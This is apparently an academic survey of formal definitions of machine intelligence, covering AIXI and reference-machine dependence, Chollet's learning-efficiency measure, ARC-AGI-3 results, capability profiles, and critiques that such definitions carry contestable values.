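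Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE updates the C-test by replacing its very simple computer with a language model. One question gives the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements in order: H, H, L, B, B, C and so on. A short program could not produce this sequence without listing it, but a language model can produce it from the hint "chemical elements".

The difficulty of a question is again a length plus the logarithm of a running time. The length depends on how likely the model is to produce the hint after seeing the sequence. If it gives the hint a probability of 1/1,024, the length is 10 bits. If it then produces 512 tokens, or pieces of text, while working out the answer, this adds 9 bits, for a total of 19. The test uses the successful hint with the lowest total among those the search finds.

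Hernández-Orallo used a small model, Qwen3-14B, to measure the difficulty of the questions. Of 151 candidates, 51 passed all the checks, including one that no other continuation was about as simple. Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each sequence. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Hernández-Orallo could compare the results of ten models with a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, and the correlation was 0.76.

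OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best. Its estimated success rate fell to two thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits and to one third at 190 bits. The estimated rate for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to the same levels at 69 and 105 bits. The hardest question had a difficulty of 380 bits, so a small model can set and check problems that much stronger models usually fail.

These correlations are impressive for such a short test, but language models both set the difficulty and took the test. The models may find the same things hard because they learned from similar text. Running time also made almost no difference, since the correlation was −0.78 when Hernández-Orallo left it out. The questions are still sequences, so a model never has to explore or act. Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a next step.

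## How the weighting of environments changes the ranking of agents

Legg and Veness tested six agents, whose ranking stayed much the same when they made small changes to their programming language. Larger changes can reverse a ranking, because universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter conceded this in 2007 but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

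### The invariance theorem

Any universal computer can run programs written for any other if it has an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. Suppose an interpreter for machine U is c bits long on machine V. An environment μ whose shortest program on U has K_U(μ) bits then has a program of K_U(μ) + c bits on V, so

K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c

The constant c is the same for every environment. An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit, so changing the machine changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

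The constant hardly matters for file compression, because 100 extra bits are negligible in a file of a billion bits. Similarly, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes to Solomonoff's prediction method. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the resulting practice, in which theorists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

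A ranking of agents lacks this protection. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so if a change of machine can alter program lengths by up to c bits, it can alter the weight by a factor of up to 2^c. In the earlier example with three environments, the shortest programs had 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the generalist scored 0.281 against the specialist's 0.069. If the programs had 4, 5 and 1 bits on another machine, the first two environments would each have a quarter of their earlier weight, and the third would have 16 times its earlier weight.

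| Environment | New weight | Specialist's weighted value | Generalist's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/16 | 0.00625 | 0.050 |
| B | 1/32 | 0.003125 | 0.01875 |
| C | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Total | | about 0.509 | about 0.169 |

No program has changed by more than four bits, yet the specialist now scores three times as high as the generalist.

Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the choice of reference machine can give any environment nearly all of the weight. To favour chess, Hibbard's machine runs it on the one-bit program "1", which gives chess a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program must begin with a long row of zeros. If the row has 11 zeros, all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. Deep Blue would then score about half its value at chess, and an agent that mastered everything except chess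 would score almost nothing.

Ordinary programming languages also favour some environments, though less drastically. Legg and Veness point out that Lisp-like languages give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while Prolog-like languages give more weight to environments with logical rules. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this could be an advantage, because a machine that makes chess easy to program could measure chess intelligence. However, using different machines to measure different abilities gives up the idea of a single scale.

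### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform badly. They start with any computable rule for choosing actions, such as always doing nothing. They then construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives the agent a reward of 0 forever once it breaks the rule. Some universal machines give nearly all the weight to this environment and a little to every other computable environment.

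Suppose the weights are 99% for the environment with hell and 1% for the usual mixture, and that following the rule has an expected value of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking the rule leads to hell with a probability of 99%, so its expected value is at most 0.01, and AIXI follows the rule. Experience cannot correct this, because both environments give the same probabilities for what the agent observes until it breaks the rule, so their weights stay at 99 to 1. AIXI will break the rule only if the expected value of following it falls to about 0.01.

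Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. With one, AIXI may predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. A forecaster who uses Solomonoff's method would recover from a bad prior, but AIXI may not, because it never sees the results of the actions it avoids. An agent that cares only about its next reward doesn't have this problem, since later punishment can't deter it.

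Another of their constructions, the *indifference prior*, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two possible actions, each program on the machine it uses begins with m extra bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action at step k whenever the kth bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every agent gets the same score. The machine is plainly artificial, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and would need to be redesigned for an agent with a longer life.

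### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence only if the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. If an AIXI agent has a dogmatic prior in favour of a terrible rule for choosing actions, its score on another machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing the measure can also give an unchanged AIXI agent a low score. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to the lowest reward forever and any other first action leads to the highest. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while some other agents score at least 0.99. Every computable rule, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum for any agent on some machine.

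Leike and Hutter also prove that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which makes AIXI's Pareto optimality trivial. If a rival does better than some agent in one environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another computable environment leads to that history, then gives maximum reward forever after the agent's action and zero reward forever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't match or beat the agent in every environment, as it would have to for the agent not to be Pareto optimal.

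Even with a bad machine, AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, and it still has the top score when measured on that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence but may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Their proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that a sensible choice of machine would be bad. Ruling out the bad ones requires an account of what makes a choice sensible.

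### Natural machines, exploration and restricted worlds

The most direct fix would be to identify a natural universal machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one from how easily universal machines simulate one another. He gave each machine a probability of simulating another, based on the length of the interpreter required, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

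Another proposal accepts a machine only if it and some agreed machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. This rules out the indifference prior for agents with long lives, but does not clearly rule out a dogmatic prior. Suppose the dogmatic prior makes AIXI obey a rule unless obeying is worth less than 0.01. The interpreter that runs the agreed machine on the dogmatic one then needs at most 7 bits. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the agreed machine and the rule, and a rule such as "do nothing" is short. Leike and Hutter's own objection is that the agreed machine would also need justifying.

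*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way to encode programs. It argues that people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding, but acknowledges that this does not solve the problem. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. It also reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff wanted the machine to reflect what the learner already knew, which makes sense for a learner but not for a scale that compares all agents, because the scale would then depend on what one of them knows.

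Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This choice deliberately favours environments that resemble ours, which makes the measure more relevant but somewhat less neutral.

Another repair is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, and whichever machine is used, its value on average approaches the best achievable from its current situation. But an agent in hell also meets this standard, because no action there would do better. BayesExp must also take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless they can count on near-maximal rewards forever, agents with such guarantees eventually either cause every conceivable event, including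 their own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it. Exploration also changes only the agent and not how it is scored, so its score still depends on the machine.

Restricting the environments to Hutter's class, where the agent can always return to any state, works if the agent plans further and further ahead, but it excludes death and every other permanent loss. Milder restrictions may not help. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing a poor slot machine forever even when a better one is available, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof of this result to classes of environments that leave out AIXI's usual mixture.

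### The case for Occam's razor

Agreeing on a reference machine would still not explain why short programs deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter's argument starts from the fact that observations alone cannot show which hypothesis is true. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski accept this in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They study surveys with missing answers, where collecting more data with the same gaps does not help.

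Dominitz and Manski disagree with Legg and Hutter's claim that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that intelligence tests reward a preference for simpler hypotheses. Dominitz and Manski reply that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. Nature combines simple particles into molecules, planets and galaxies, so simplicity and complexity exist side by side. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which explicitly avoids assuming that the truth is simple.

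Their objection is fair, because the tests show what people value, not how the world is. But some preference for simplicity is unavoidable when there are infinitely many environments. If the weights sum to at most 1, fewer than a thousand environments can weigh more than a thousandth each, so the rest, including those with very long programs, must weigh very little. This does not determine how to rank the environments with short programs, which carry most of the weight.

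Dominitz and Manski also object that scientists who follow Occam's razor pick one hypothesis when they could report what follows from each plausible one. This objection does not apply to AIXI, which keeps every program that fits its history. Their complaint that "simplicity" is vague is stronger. Kolmogorov complexity makes the word exact, but only after someone has chosen a machine. Halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity is a further assumption, since dividing it by four would also favour simple environments.

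Finally, the argument moves from what an agent should believe to how an examiner should score it. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor correctly, so they weight the environments as such an agent would. Hibbard objects that the programs in this measure are questions rather than answers. A shorter answer may be better, but a longer program is often a harder question, which arguably deserves more marks. Legg and Hutter are right that an environment's complexity doesn't always match its difficulty, but someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems has little reason to accept their weights.

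Dominitz and Manski prefer to start by discarding an action if some alternative does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. They then look for a reasonable choice among the rest, without expecting a single best one. But Leike and Hutter showed that when all computable environments are considered, every policy is Pareto optimal, so the first step would discard nothing. A decision maker must therefore use judgement, either to weight the environments or to rule some out in advance.

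### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics, including Edmonds, argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for algorithms that label objects. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels seen so far carry no information about the others. Any algorithm then gets, on average, half of the unseen labels wrong when there are two possible labels, and 90% wrong when there are ten.

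Hibbard proved a similar result for agents in finite worlds that never return to the same state. If all worlds of the same size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards.

Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight environments equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) helps to explain why equal weights are a strange choice. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a thousand can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string, so an equal weighting tests agents almost entirely on noise. A preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on how simple real problems are.

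Legg and Hutter's answer refutes the claim that universal intelligence is impossible, but unequal weights alone do not ensure that agents get different scores. The indifference prior is also based on program lengths on a universal machine, yet it gives every agent with a fixed lifetime the same score. Their answer therefore depends on a sensible reference machine as well as on Occam's razor.

### Time, reward and punishment

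*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free". Time preference is among the choices it leaves open, and Genewein and colleagues confirm that no unique solution exists for tasks without a fixed length. This choice can change the ranking of the two agents compared earlier, one that earns 0.9 at every step and an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the explorer's value is about 0.21, so it ranks below the steady agent. With a factor of 0.999, its value is about 0.94, so it ranks above. The order changes at a factor of about 0.998.

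Legg and Hutter avoided a discount factor by capping each environment's total reward at 1, but Legg and Veness could not use the cap in their test because they had no practical way to tell whether a program would stay within it. They also rejected ordinary discounting because it gives the least weight to later steps, when an agent has learnt the most. They chose fixed-length trials in which every step counts equally. Hibbard suggests weighting time differently in different environments, because agents need longer to learn complex ones.

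The cap also affects the ranking. Perfect play in the playground slide game earns a total of 1/3, so the game can contribute at most a third of its weight to an agent's score. If the length of its program stayed the same, tripling the rewards would triple the game's influence without making the task any harder.

Alexander and Hutter also allow punishments, with rewards between −1 and 1, so an agent that consistently earns punishments has negative intelligence. They describe symmetric machines, on which every environment has an equally weighted twin with its rewards and punishments exchanged. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that always repeats the same action, earns opposite scores in an environment and its twin, so its intelligence is exactly zero. Requiring each program to begin with a word that indicates whether to reverse the rewards makes a machine symmetric. Symmetry removes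 any bias between an environment and its twin, but a machine could still give most of the weight to chess and its twin.

A negative score also may not mean low intelligence. Someone who answers every question wrong in a true-or-false test probably knows all the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value of the score equally valid, as a measure of how consistently an agent pushes rewards to either extreme. Taking the absolute value moves an agent with a score of −0.4 from below an agent that acts at random to above it.

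### Weighting tasks by human interest

Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. For instance, AIXI must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as the range of tasks expands towards all computable tasks, but on a fixed set of tasks a specialised algorithm may continue to outperform it.

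Giving these tasks extra weight preserves more of the theorems. Every computable task still has some weight, and an AIXI agent with the same weights still gets the top score by construction. One way to add the weight is to choose a different reference machine. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, in which case whoever selects the sources would be choosing the weights.

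The larger drawback of the new proposal is that it is less neutral. Legg and Hutter saw it as a merit that their measure was not centred on humans and did not depend on subjective criteria. The new proposal requires someone to decide what people care about now and predict what they will care about later, which may also involve political and ethical values. Q-learning did as well as people in small abstract worlds. The new measure would probably rank people well above it, but partly because someone had chosen the tasks with people in mind.

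## Hard cases and rival definitions

Versions of Legg and Hutter's measure can weight successes differently, but they all count only success. This causes problems when a machine succeeds without thinking, when a child could succeed but doesn't care to, and when a system succeeds because it has already seen almost everything. The AI researchers Pei Wang, François Chollet and Ben Goertzel have proposed definitions that treat some of these cases differently.

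### The giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up each reply in a table, which lists a sensible next remark for every possible conversation so far. Nobody could build it, because a keyboard with 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the table is finite, so the machine is logically possible, and Block thought it had no real intelligence.

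Legg and Hutter admit that the same machine could challenge their measure. A complete table is a rule from histories to actions, which is all that their definition of an agent requires. If a brilliant woman and a table would respond identically to every history, they are formally the same agent and get the same score. A finite table eventually runs out, but this barely affects its score because total reward is capped, so rewards after some late step add almost nothing. If each step allows only finitely many observations and rewards, a long enough table can get arbitrarily close to the woman's score.

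Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They respond similarly to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They argue that their measure already includes understanding if it improves performance, and they are not sure how anyone would define understanding that has no measurable effect.

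The reply works for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, since a customer would get the same answers from the table as from the woman. It works less well as an account of what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter relied on ordinary judgement when they used the example of a rat with human abilities to reject definitions that count resources. If that judgement counts against those definitions, it should also count against calling the table intelligent. Someone also had to work out the entries, so it is natural to credit that person with the intelligence.

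### The child who does not care

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, each question shows a series of shapes and the test-taker picks the next one. Suppose a girl gets 90% right on Monday, when her parents have promised her a trip to the zoo, and 30% on Tuesday, when she would rather be outside. Her success at the examiner's task fell by two thirds, but few people would say she became less intelligent overnight.

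Legg and Hutter discuss agents that have no goal, or no desire to use their intelligence on their surroundings, and call such intelligence "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". This is fair for an agent that never pursues anything, but the girl pursues many things. Her parents can observe her intelligence when she talks her way out of the test. It also has practical consequences, because a school that relied on Tuesday's result would put her in the wrong class.

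A sensible examiner would look for a better reward, as animal trainers do, but the formula cannot express this. It treats the agent as a fixed rule from histories to actions and the reward as one of the numbers the agent receives, so an agent that ignores the reward is a bad agent. To say that the girl *could* have done better, we have to separate what she is able to do from what she wants, and the rule does not separate them. Chen comes closer by defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The girl may predict the right shape without bothering to point to it, though an examiner would still need a way to find out whether she had.

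Defining intelligence as success also makes it true by definition that greater intelligence is never a disadvantage overall. Traders might prefer a simple program because they can see that it is too simple to cheat them. If such situations are common enough for the simple program to earn more in total than a sophisticated rival, the definition counts it as more intelligent. Yet whether sophistication is an advantage in such a world seems like an empirical question.

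### Success that comes from data

Suppose two applicants each score 80% in an exam, but one has worked through 10,000 past papers and the other has seen ten. Most people would guess that the second is more intelligent. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, similarly argues that unlimited training data lets AI developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself can generalise.

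Legg and Hutter point out that their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from past data. This is true of agents that start without experience. But a model follows a different rule after training than before, and the formula can score either version. If training has prepared the model for many environments, it will do well in them from the first step, and its score will not reflect how much data the training took.

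Genewein and colleagues have a better answer, which is to score the learning procedure instead of the finished model. They would compare AIXI with a model's architecture and training algorithm, using the average reward collected over a whole lifetime, so mistakes made in training would count. The first applicant's score would then include every error in the 10,000 practice papers.

This answer holds if someone decides when a lifetime begins. For a language model, the start of training is a reasonable choice, though a company choosing between two finished models has good reason to score them as they are after training. For a person, starting at birth leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain.

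### Wang on insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Block's table contains every answer it will need and never adapts, so it is not intelligent by this definition. An exam candidate who has memorised the answers also shows little intelligence, at least until they have to adapt to an unfamiliar question.

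Legg and Hutter object that mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They say it is superfluous if every real system has limited resources, and wrong if someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The first part of the objection fails because systems with the same resources can use them well or badly. Bounded optimality defines this difference precisely by comparing programs on the same machine.

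Wang's definition makes a shortage of knowledge and resources a condition of intelligence. This is a problem because AIXI, with its unlimited computation, does not qualify, and a machine could in principle lose its intelligence by getting more memory. The problem arises mainly for idealised agents, since real machines will probably always face more than they can know or calculate. A greater practical drawback is that the definition provides no scale, so it cannot rank two systems that both adapt.

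Wang also applied Carnap's criteria for exact concepts to definitions of intelligence, and Chen's comparison follows his. By those criteria, Wang's definition is closer to ordinary usage than Legg and Hutter's in the case of the table, but it is less exact.

### Chollet on learning efficiency

In 2019 Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it experienced and how hard it was to generalise. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

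generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that remains to be found after fitting the training examples in the simplest way. It is 0 if the examples give the whole solution away.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that is already in the system before training. Chollet's priors are built-in knowledge, unlike the weights on environments that the word means elsewhere in this field.
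- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

Chollet then averages over the possible courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill, and over tasks, weighting each task by how much it matters.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the simplest program that fits the training examples leaves 500 of those bits unexplained. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Four invented systems all reach the required skill:

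| System | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Learner with more built in | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Table containing the whole solution | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner that needs many repetitions | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.125 |

Legg and Hutter's measure would not distinguish these systems by their final skill. Chollet's formula gives the fast learner a score 16 times that of the slow learner, which needed many repetitions. This fits the judgement about the two applicants. But the formula also ranks the table above the slow learner, which seems wrong. Chollet would presumably respond by testing systems on tasks their developers did not anticipate, where the slow learner might eventually succeed and the table would fail.

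The formula does not help the girl, because training that leaves her below the required skill adds nothing to her score. It is also no more computable than Legg and Hutter's, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right, since a retired mathematician who learns slowly but still solves hard problems has not obviously stopped being intelligent.

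### Goertzel on relevance and resources

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, keeps Legg and Hutter's weighted sum but replaces the weights. Their environments come with goals attached, whereas his agents receive each goal g as a separate input. Leaving aside the length of time allowed for each goal, his *pragmatic general intelligence* is

Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

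Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is the agent's expected success. The weights can reflect whatever goals and environments are relevant, instead of program length. Giving the agent its goal directly also makes it easier to tell whether it failed at the task or never worked out what the task was, but this does not help when the agent knows the goal and ignores it.

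A second version, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, divides each success by the resources used. The lookup table would score almost nothing because of its size. But division also favours very small programs. A program that succeeds at a level of 0.8 using 100 units of resources gets 0.008, while one that succeeds at 0.01 using a tenth of a unit gets 0.1. Legg and Hutter's rat is a good objection to this measure, which can rank a nearly useless program above a capable one because it uses so few resources. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this problem, which is to treat low resource use as a separate aim and balance it against success.

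### What a perfect ARC score means

Chollet's definition has had the most influence on how researchers test current AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC series, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize foundation's 2026 results post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

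GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% only with the adapted setup.

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's September result to the setup, or "harness".

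That headline overstates the result, because the adapted setup gives the model its own earlier work, not solutions. A person who forgot everything except a few notes would also do worse. The formal framework treats the model with each setup as a different agent, so both scores are correct. Comparing two models is fair only if their setups suit them equally well, which is harder to arrange than using the same setup for both.

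The result is strong evidence for part of what Chollet means by intelligence. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, so it learned from very little experience within a game. But the formula also counts priors and earlier training. ARC Prize tries to limit their influence by building the games from basic concepts everyone has, yet a model may still have learned useful strategies from a vast amount of text and practice. Nobody knows how much of each solution the model had before it started playing, so nobody can calculate the denominator of Chollet's fraction.

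Developers' own ideas can also supply part of the solution. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on limited hardware. It did not train on the test games, but it had instructions to try short series of actions and to keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder credits the score to many such design and training choices, none of which was decisive on its own.

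*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls success on ARC impressive but not proof of AGI, and considers the robustness of the model's abilities the key open question. ARC Prize would agree that success is not proof, since it describes the tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI and replaces them as AI improves. No finite test can confirm that a system meets a definition requiring *any* skill a human can acquire, though a single failure can show that it does not. The perfect score therefore does not undermine the definition, but it removes one of the clearest examples of people learning more efficiently than machines.

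### One number or a profile

These formulas all reduce an agent's performance to a single number. In 2022, Russell called a single scale "completely inapplicable" to machines and concluded that there will be no one moment when AI exceeds human intelligence. His examples were a search engine and a chess program, neither of which could both remember and plan. Today's leading models can do both, so the contrast between their strengths and weaknesses is less extreme, but their abilities are still uneven.

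Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, therefore assess ten broad abilities separately, then combine the scores into a total, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A total like this can hide a serious gap. With equal weights, a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets 90%, the same as one that scores 90% on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness and so looks more general than it is. For instance, a model that cannot form lasting memories might reread a long record of its past each time it needs to recall something.

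Morris and colleagues judge systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that their performance levels run from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. Like Legg and Hutter, they judge what a system can do and not how it does it, so they would have to accept the lookup table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised them for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

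Goertzel also has a formula for generality, or breadth. He takes the share of an agent's total success that comes from each context and calculates the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. An agent that does equally well in four equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, while one that gets 97% of its success from a single context has about 0.24 bits. An agent that does equally badly in all four also has 2 bits, so breadth is useful only alongside a measure of ability. Goertzel doubts that any number or list of numbers captures intelligence as a whole.

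Profiles based on human abilities also face objections. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that humans are themselves specialists, good at what mattered in evolution but worse at chess than a simple program. Genewein and colleagues partly address the first objection with a fixed comparison, requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010.

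They also deny that uneven abilities count against a single scale. On their account, Legg and Hutter's measure rises smoothly as ideal algorithms get more computing power, while a particular system may still be well above human level at some tasks and below it at others. They are right that a single scale allows for uneven abilities, since any weighted sum can combine uneven scores. But this does not fully answer Russell, because changing the weights can reverse the ranking here too. For example, giving planning more weight than memory can move a system with a good memory that plans badly from above a system with the opposite strengths to below it.

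The weights matter much less when one system is better at everything. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found something close to this among the AI systems it assessed. They had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, with language and factual knowledge among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest, and differed mainly in overall level. A single number may therefore rank similar AI systems quite reliably, but ranking a language model against a person, whose strengths are different, would still depend on the weights.

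## Whether definitions of intelligence carry contestable values

Any single score for systems with different strengths depends on weights, and someone has to choose them. Some philosophers and AI ethicists regard such choices as ethical or political, even when researchers write them as mathematics. Their criticism amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Intelligence is a *thick* concept, which means that calling someone intelligent describes and praises them at once.
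2. Some of the praise remains when researchers replace the everyday word with an exact definition.
3. People reasonably disagree about what deserves this praise.

If all three are true, anyone who adopts a formal definition of intelligence takes a side in a dispute about values, whether they mean to or not.

### Description and praise in one word

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that "intelligent" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and commends. "Brave", for example, describes someone as having faced danger and commends them for it. The paper also argues that people have used the praise contained in "intelligent" to justify the power of some groups over others.

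Cave starts with Plato's *Republic*, which describes the ideal ruler as a philosopher who has a good memory and learns quickly. A generation later, Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are born to rule and others to be ruled, and that reason marks out the rulers. This idea had less influence while Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability and kings ruled by divine or inherited right. It became useful again from the seventeenth century, when Europeans wanted a justification for conquering and enslaving people abroad.

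In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton tried to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by giving "more suitable" people a better chance of prevailing over others. According to Cave, the word "intelligence" was uncommon in English until then and came into wide use as part of eugenic thinking.

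In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test to find children so far behind that they needed special education. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement then turned it into a scale for ranking everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman of Stanford University, published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that research would discover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

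During the First World War, the group tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton University used the results in a 1923 book that ranked "Nordic" people highest, other Europeans lower and Black Americans lowest. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as Nazism took hold. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

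Cave adds that this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He also doesn't want people to abandon the word "intelligence". In *Education without intelligence*, Gatley (2025) asks the more radical question of whether to eliminate the concept from discussions of education.

The history clearly shows that people have used "intelligent" as praise and have denied rights to those they considered unintelligent. It is weaker evidence that praise is part of the word's meaning. People also value physical strength, and armies select for it, but saying that someone can lift 100 kilograms is not in itself praise. Intelligence could likewise be an ability that people happen to value. Ordinary usage is mixed, since "an intelligent decision" is normally a compliment, while someone who calls a fraudster intelligent need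 not approve of him. Cave is therefore right about much everyday usage, but a formal definition might describe the ability without implying praise.

### Choices in definitions of artificial general intelligence

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that values are hard to keep out of definitions of intelligence. They examined influential accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-level AI for choices that evidence alone could not settle. They discuss the definitions of Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Morris and colleagues, as well as OpenAI's charter, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test, and philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence.

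| Account | What it treats as important | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues include tasks that people value for other reasons |
| Morris and colleagues | Mental tasks, but not physical ones | Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home |
| Chollet | The abilities of an individual system | Bostrom also counts the combined abilities of firms, countries and humanity |
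| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals, whatever they are | Intelligence could include judging which goals are worth pursuing |

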